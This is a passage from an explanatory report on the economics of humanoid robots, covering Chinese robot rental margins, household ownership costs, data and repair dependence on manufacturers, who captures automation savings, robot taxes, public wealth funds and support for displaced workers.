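or about $21,000. That is an excellent return on a machine that costs $12,500, so other people will buy one too. The profit disappears if competition pushes the rent down to about 1,570 yuan a day, or if the rent stays the same but bookings fall to about 20 days a year.

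In the long run, competition should leave the owner with roughly what the same money could have earned elsewhere. At a 5 per cent return, that is 4,250 yuan ($625) a year. An owner who also operates the robot will earn a wage too, but that pays for their own work. A cheaper robot would bring its owner less income, because more people could afford to compete and the same rate of return on a smaller investment yields less money.

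China may already be close to this point. Caijing's *机器人“时薪”暴跌七成* (2026) reports that about 153,000 companies had registered for robot rental by April, and cites a forecast that the market will exceed 10 billion yuan this year. That would average about 65,000 yuan ($9,600) in revenue per company, which is what one G1 brings in over 22 days of rental. The average is crude, since many of these companies may own no robots or rent out other things too, but it suggests that most of them can't be making a living from robot rental.

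Small owners also have to compete with manufacturers, which can gain data as well as rent. *Renting robots, by the month* (Liu Qiyu, 2026) describes a household robot that costs more than 20,000 yuan to build and rents for 3,000 yuan a month. The manufacturer recovers the production cost after about seven months of rent, not counting repairs. *China’s Robot Rental Market on the Rise Amid Industrial Growth* (China Money Network, 2026) explains that household rentals also provide data from many different homes. A manufacturer can therefore accept a rent that would be too low for a family that bought its robot at the retail price.

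### Starting a business with more than a robot

Extra equipment can raise a small business owner's income when the business is short of money. In *Returns to Capital in Microenterprises* (2008), Suresh de Mel, David McKenzie and Christopher Woodruff tested this with about 400 very small businesses in Sri Lanka, such as food sellers and people who sewed clothes or repaired bicycles. They gave randomly chosen owners grants worth about $100 or $200, some as cash and others as equipment or stock. The grants raised monthly profits by about 5 per cent of their value, a much higher return than the interest rate on most loans.

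The result supports giving poor business owners access to capital, but it doesn't suggest that a household robot would earn much. The grants raised profits by only $5 to $10 a month. Even if a much larger investment earned the same rate, an owner would need about $107,000 of equipment to match the American median wage. The average gain for women was close to zero. Only some businesses got grants, so the experiment measures how much an owner gains from extra capital when many competitors don't get it. If every tailor in town gets the same sewing robot, most of the benefit could go to customers.

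The work a robot does is easy to copy, so the best prospects are probably businesses that already have something competitors can't buy, such as their own designs and established customers. A furniture maker with a good reputation could have a two-armed robot sand chairs while she designs the next one and talks to customers. She would be in the workshop anyway, so she could step in when the robot got stuck and wouldn't have to pay a supervisor. If the robot frees three hours a day and each hour saved lets her sell another $30 worth of chairs, she earns about $22,500 more over 250 days, before the cost of materials. She still needs enough orders, which could be hard to find if many of her neighbours have lost their jobs.

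People could also earn money by repairing robots, but as with operating them, they would be paid for their labour rather than for owning a robot. A local mechanic would need spare parts, manuals and access to the software, which the manufacturer may not provide.

### Software, repairs and accidents

A family that owns a robot can still depend on its maker every day if the robot runs on a cloud model. If the model's supplier doubles its price, the family has to pay or go back to a less capable robot. A household that keeps its own copy of an open model, such as π0 from Physical Intelligence, can continue to use it whatever the developer does.

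The supplier can also go out of business. Embodied, the American company behind Moxie, an $800 robot companion for children, announced in December 2024 that it was closing. Moxie relied on cloud servers to hold a conversation, so even undamaged robots could stop talking. The company later released software that let technically minded owners run their own server. A sudden shutdown would cost a family more if it had replaced its cleaner with a household robot.

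Repair laws offer robot owners limited protection so far. A European Union directive that took effect for consumers in July 2026 makes manufacturers repair products such as washing machines and vacuum cleaners at a reasonable price after the guarantee ends. The list of covered products that legislators adopted in 2024 doesn't include humanoids. Without a similar rule, a maker could charge $3,000 for a new hand or refuse to sell one, and the owner of a $20,000 robot would have little choice.

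People who depend on remote operators also let them see into their homes. Tau's robots have cameras on the head and both wrists, and customers can't turn off recording. KTVU reports that the company keeps the video indefinitely unless the customer asks for its deletion, and trains its models on unblurred faces. Tau can't remove a visit's data from a model it has already trained. The robots stay out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer chooses otherwise, and their microphones are off. According to The Robot Report, 1X promises to blur faces and lets owners mark areas off-limits to NEO.

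These recordings can be valuable. An executive at a training centre told Liu and He that Chinese humanoid makers pay up to $150 an hour for data on physical tasks, although staff at another centre told Reuters that their data sold for little. Tau's customers pay $30 an hour and also supply video of their homes. In principle, a family could ask for a discount in return for its data, but it has little bargaining power when a company can record in thousands of other homes.

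Accidents are a bigger risk for people who rent out a robot than for those who only use one at home. In March 2026, a humanoid performing martial arts in a shopping centre in Shandong struck a boy who had crossed the safety barrier, according to Caijing. Rental contracts there seldom specify who is responsible for an accident, and a local operator said rental companies usually accept full liability to keep the customer. One serious injury could cost a small owner far more than a year's profit. Insurers have begun offering cover, and in April a Chinese insurer paid out 5,977 yuan (about $880) after a rented robot toppled. In California, a county official has proposed permits for commercial humanoids, which would help the county track safety problems and job losses, KQED reports.

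Many families would also have to borrow the money. A five-year loan of $20,000 at 12 per cent interest costs about $445 a month. That is $5,340 a year instead of $4,000, which reduces the couple's $3,800 gain to less than $2,500 before maintenance. Renting a NEO costs more, at $499 a month. Someone who has just lost a job may also struggle to convince a lender that they can make the payments.

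## Who would receive the gains from robot work, and could they be shared?

If most families gain from robots, they will gain from machines that somebody else owns. The humanoid in the earlier cost example does an hour of human work for $18.40, which is $11.60 less than the $30 a worker costs. Each year it does about as much work as one full-time worker (2,000 hours), so it saves about $23,200. The warehouse that buys the robot gets this saving first but may not keep it.

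### Where a dollar of savings goes

If rival warehouses buy the same robots, they will undercut one another until customers get most of the savings. A warehouse with no close rival can leave its prices alone and keep the savings as profit. Its remaining workers may get a share if they have a strong union or skills that are hard to replace. Landlords can also benefit, because if robots make warehouses near a big city more profitable, companies will bid more for the few suitable sites.

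A supplier can take its share before any of this happens. If only one company sells a model that can do the job, it can charge almost $23,200 a year for the software and still leave the warehouse slightly better off. Now suppose a free, open model can run the same robot at 40 per cent of a person's pace, compared with 50 per cent for the paid model. With the free model, the robot does an hour's worth of human work for about $23, which saves the warehouse $7. The paid model saves only another $4.60, which limits its price to about $9,200 a year. The supplier can now take at most 40 cents of each dollar saved, and the rest goes to the warehouse or its customers.

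The price of the best model therefore depends on how good the second-best one is. Similarly, the owner of a patented robot hand can usually stop others from copying it for up to 20 years, but can only charge extra for what the hand does better than the best alternative.

Robot hardware looks fairly competitive so far. Chinese companies dominate the humanoid market, but there are many such companies, and Unitree's gross margin has already narrowed. The American ban on new models of foreign robots could raise domestic makers' profit margins. The market for the AI models that control robots could become more concentrated than the hardware market, because a company with many robots at work collects data that its rivals lack. OpenAI's general-purpose models are starting to control robots directly, and Alexander reports that the company plans to demonstrate its own humanoid in 2027. Open models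 such as π0 limit what any supplier can charge, but only while they remain nearly as good as proprietary ones.

### Who owns the companies

Most of what the companies keep goes to people who are already rich. The table shows how ownership of shares and mutual funds was divided among American households in the third quarter of 2025. The lower two figures come from the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). The upper two are derived from the Federal Reserve's dollar amounts, which imply a total of about $56 trillion.

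| Households, by wealth | Share of equities and mutual funds |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | about 50% |
| Next 9% | about 37% |
| Next 40% | 11.6% |
| Poorest half | 1.1% |

In 1989, households in the top half but below the top tenth held 17.2 per cent. These figures leave out shares that pension funds hold for workers, so they somewhat overstate the concentration. Still, a Gallup survey from April 2026, reported by KBEW 98 Country, found that 58 per cent of American adults owned some stock.

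Suppose robots add $100 billion a year to profits, and American households receive all of it in proportion to the company shares they own. With about 135 million households, one in the poorest half would get $16 a year on average, and one in the richest 1 per cent would get about $37,000.

### Own the machine or wait for a cheque?

The Harvard economist Richard Freeman (2015) argues in *Who owns the robots rules the world* that "workers need to own part of the capital stock that substitutes for them". He points out that labour's share of national income fell in 26 of 30 rich countries between 1990 and 2009. He imagines a machine that can do your job and earn what you earn. If you own it, you keep your income without having to work, but if somebody else owns it, they get the income and you have to look for other work, probably at lower pay.

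The weak point of this thought experiment is its assumption that the machine keeps earning the old wage. Once many people own one, competition will push its earnings down, as it did for rented humanoids in China. Lasting profits go to the owners of things that others can't easily copy, such as city land or a dominant robot model. Workers would do better to own shares in such assets than to own a robot each. Freeman's later paper, *Ownership when AI robots do more of the work* (2018), also calls for broader investment through pension funds, mutual funds and public wealth funds.

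Freeman doubts that governments will redistribute enough, because unions have weakened and budgets are tight. Elon Musk expects them to. In an April 2026 post, reproduced in Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026), he called for "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government". He argued that this wouldn't cause inflation, because AI and robots would increase output "far in excess of the increase in the money supply". According to Fortune (2026), Musk has also told The Economist that "money won't matter" by 2036, in which case the cheques would be unnecessary.

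Abundance can't replace an income by itself, because "people have to have money to buy it", as Martin Ford, who wrote *Rise of the Robots*, says in Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs*. He also thinks the AI economy can't succeed without a way to give consumers purchasing power. That is less certain, because companies can sell to the rich. CBS News reports that the top tenth of earners already accounted for nearly half of American consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025.

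Musk's claim about inflation could be right on average and still leave some people worse off. Suppose cheques raise everyone's spending by half and robots double the output of ordinary goods. People still spend a third of their money on housing, and the number of homes doesn't change. Goods then cost a quarter less and rents rise by half, so the average price level is

(1/3 × 1.5) + (2/3 × 0.75) = 1

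There is no inflation overall, but a displaced worker who spent half the old wage on rent, and now gets a cheque equal to that wage, would need 12.5 per cent more to live as before. ECAEF makes a similar objection about metals and energy, which would remain scarce even if labour were free. The basic-income scholar Karl Widerquist (2026), in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, calls the no-inflation prediction possible but "wishful thinking". Cheques funded by taxes would cause less inflation than cheques funded by newly created money, but taxpayers would bear the cost.

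Noreena Hertz, writing in Arab News, worries more about power. She argues that under a universal high income, AI's chips, models and platforms would "remain firmly in the hands of an extraordinarily wealthy few", while everyone else would get a sum "enough to live on but not enough to challenge those in power". A government can also reduce such payments in its next budget, whereas shareholders have a legal claim on a company's profits.

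### Why economists favour small robot taxes

Bill Gates proposed in 2017 that companies pay tax on robots that replace workers, to make up for the tax those workers used to pay. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) gives a reason for the tax other than lost revenue, because automation increases total tax revenue in its model.

In that model, the government can see what people earn but not how many hours they work to earn it. Suppose a packer makes $20 an hour and an engineer $60. The packer has to work 40 hours to earn $800, while the engineer needs only about 13. If the government gives generous help to everyone who earns $800 a week, some engineers will cut their hours to qualify. Robots make this worse by widening the gap between the two wages. A robot tax narrows the gap slightly, so the government can afford to help packers more, but it also leads companies to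 use fewer robots and produce less.

Rebelo and colleagues fitted the model to American data and found that the best robot tax was 5.1 per cent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 per cent in the next, 0.6 per cent in the third, and zero after that. The tax helps people who chose routine work long ago and can't change occupation. Once they have retired, it no longer serves a purpose, because younger people can train for work that robots make more valuable. That assumption may not hold for robots that run on VLAs. If these robots also learn the jobs that younger people train for, the case for ending the tax is weaker.

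Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, rely less on a particular model of the economy. They start from Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates of how robots changed high and low wages in the United States. The published version of their study supports a tax of 1 to 3.7 per cent of a robot's value, according to MIT's *Should we tax robots?* They also show that the best tax can fall as robots improve, even while inequality grows. Their comparison with trade suggests that this is because a robot tax distorts more of the economy as robots spread. Chinese imports affect relative wages about as much as robots do but make up much more of the economy, so a tariff does more damage for the same benefit, and the best tariff is at most about 0.1 per cent.

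A 3.7 per cent tax on the $29,600 humanoid is about $1,100, which adds 18 cents to the cost of having the robot do an hour's worth of human work. Few employers would change their plans because of it. It wouldn't pay for a basic income either. If Americans bought all 750,000 humanoids in IDC's forecast for 2030, the tax would raise about $820 million, or $3 for each adult. American tariffs on Chinese humanoids, at about 40 per cent, are already more than ten times as high as this tax. South Korea's 2017 reform, often called the first robot tax, only reduced a tax break for companies that invested in automation.

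Both studies assume that robot makers compete until they earn no extra profit. A monopoly supplier that charges $23,200 a year for software it can copy almost for free could pay half of that price in tax and still want to sell it. Taxing this profit would raise money without making robots more expensive, though it would reduce the reward for developing a better model.

### How large would a public fund have to be?

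A public wealth fund owns shares on behalf of citizens, so people can receive a return on capital without having savings. To pay N adults y dollars a year each, at a rate of return r, the fund needs

F = N × y / r

The table assumes 270 million American adults and a return of 5 per cent.

| Yearly payment per adult | Total per year | Fund needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $270 billion | $5.4 trillion |
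| $10,000 | $2.7 trillion | $54 trillion |
| $64,000 (the median full-time wage) | $17.3 trillion | $346 trillion |

A payment of $10,000 would take a fund almost as large as all the shares and mutual funds that American households own.

If the fund received the full $23,200 that each humanoid saves in a year, paying every adult $10,000 would take about 116 million humanoids. Each would do the work of one full-time worker, and the country employs roughly 160 million people. Customers would get no price cuts, because all the savings would go to the fund. If a robot could do an hour's worth of human work for $5 instead of $18.40, it would save $50,000 a year, and 54 million robots would be enough. A high income for everyone therefore depends on much cheaper robots, or on robots that produce much more than the workers they replace.

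Most existing funds began with oil revenue. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), found that the dividend hadn't reduced overall employment, though the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. The dividend was $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. State politicians set the amount in each year's budget, which supports Hertz's concern. Norway's fund holds about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 per inhabitant, but the government spends the returns on public services instead of sending cheques.

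The United States would have to buy shares or take them from their owners. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders released a bill that would give the government a 50 per cent share in leading AI companies, with the money going towards dividends, housing and other public needs (Bramwell, 2026, *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*). At a 5 per cent return, that share would yield about $93 a year per adult for every $1 trillion the companies are worth. In April, OpenAI proposed taxes on automated labour and a fund that would get part of its initial money from AI companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the plan a starting point (The Next Web, 2026).

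Universal capital accounts give each person their own investments, which a later government can't cut as easily as regular payments. Under a 2025 law, the US Treasury puts $1,000 into an account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At 5 per cent a year, that grows to about $2,400 by age 18, which would then yield about $120 a year at the same rate. Britain's Child Trust Funds did something similar for children born between 2002 and 2011. In 2024, the tax authority said more than 670,000 young adults hadn't claimed theirs.

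### Help for people who lose their jobs

A universal payment gives a displaced packer no more than anyone else. Employee ownership has the same limitation. Suppose 1,000 workers own 30 per cent of a warehouse company, which replaces 100 of them with robots and keeps all the savings as profit. Each worker's part of those savings is about $700 a year. That is extra income for the 900 who still have jobs, but the other 100 have each lost a job worth $60,000 a year in pay and benefits, and may have to sell their shares when they leave.

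Freeman adds that companies perform better on average when their workers have a stake in them. The effect seems small. *Employee Ownership and Firm Performance* (O'Boyle, Patel and Gonzalez-Mulé, 2016) combined 102 samples of companies and found a correlation of only 0.04 between employee ownership and performance.

Wage insurance is meant for people who have to take a lower-paid job. An American programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade paid those aged 50 and over half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone who went from $1,232 a week to $900 would have received $166 a week, reaching the $10,000 cap after about 14 months. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared workers just above and below the age limit. Those who qualified found work sooner and earned more in total over the following years,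 and the programme appears to have paid for itself. It stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022.

The same programme paid for retraining. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) found that workers who got this help earned about $50,000 more over ten years than similar workers who didn't, although the yearly gain had disappeared by the end. Wage insurance and retraining both work only if employers are hiring, and neither will help for long if robots learn the new job soon after the worker does.

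Some proposals from 2026 are meant to prepare for a shortage of jobs. Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill in October that would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped (CBS News, *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*, 2026). Representative Greg Casar's bill, introduced in August, would tax AI tokens and use the money to create jobs in building, child care and elder care if AI caused mass unemployment (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly has proposed taxing technology companies to pay for an "AI Horizon Fund" for workers (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'*, 2026).

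A token tax could easily miss robots. A VLA that uses flow matching outputs continuous numbers instead of tokens, and a warehouse can run one on its own computers without buying tokens. Unless the law defined tokens very broadly, the warehouse could replace its packers with robots without paying into the fund meant to help those workers.
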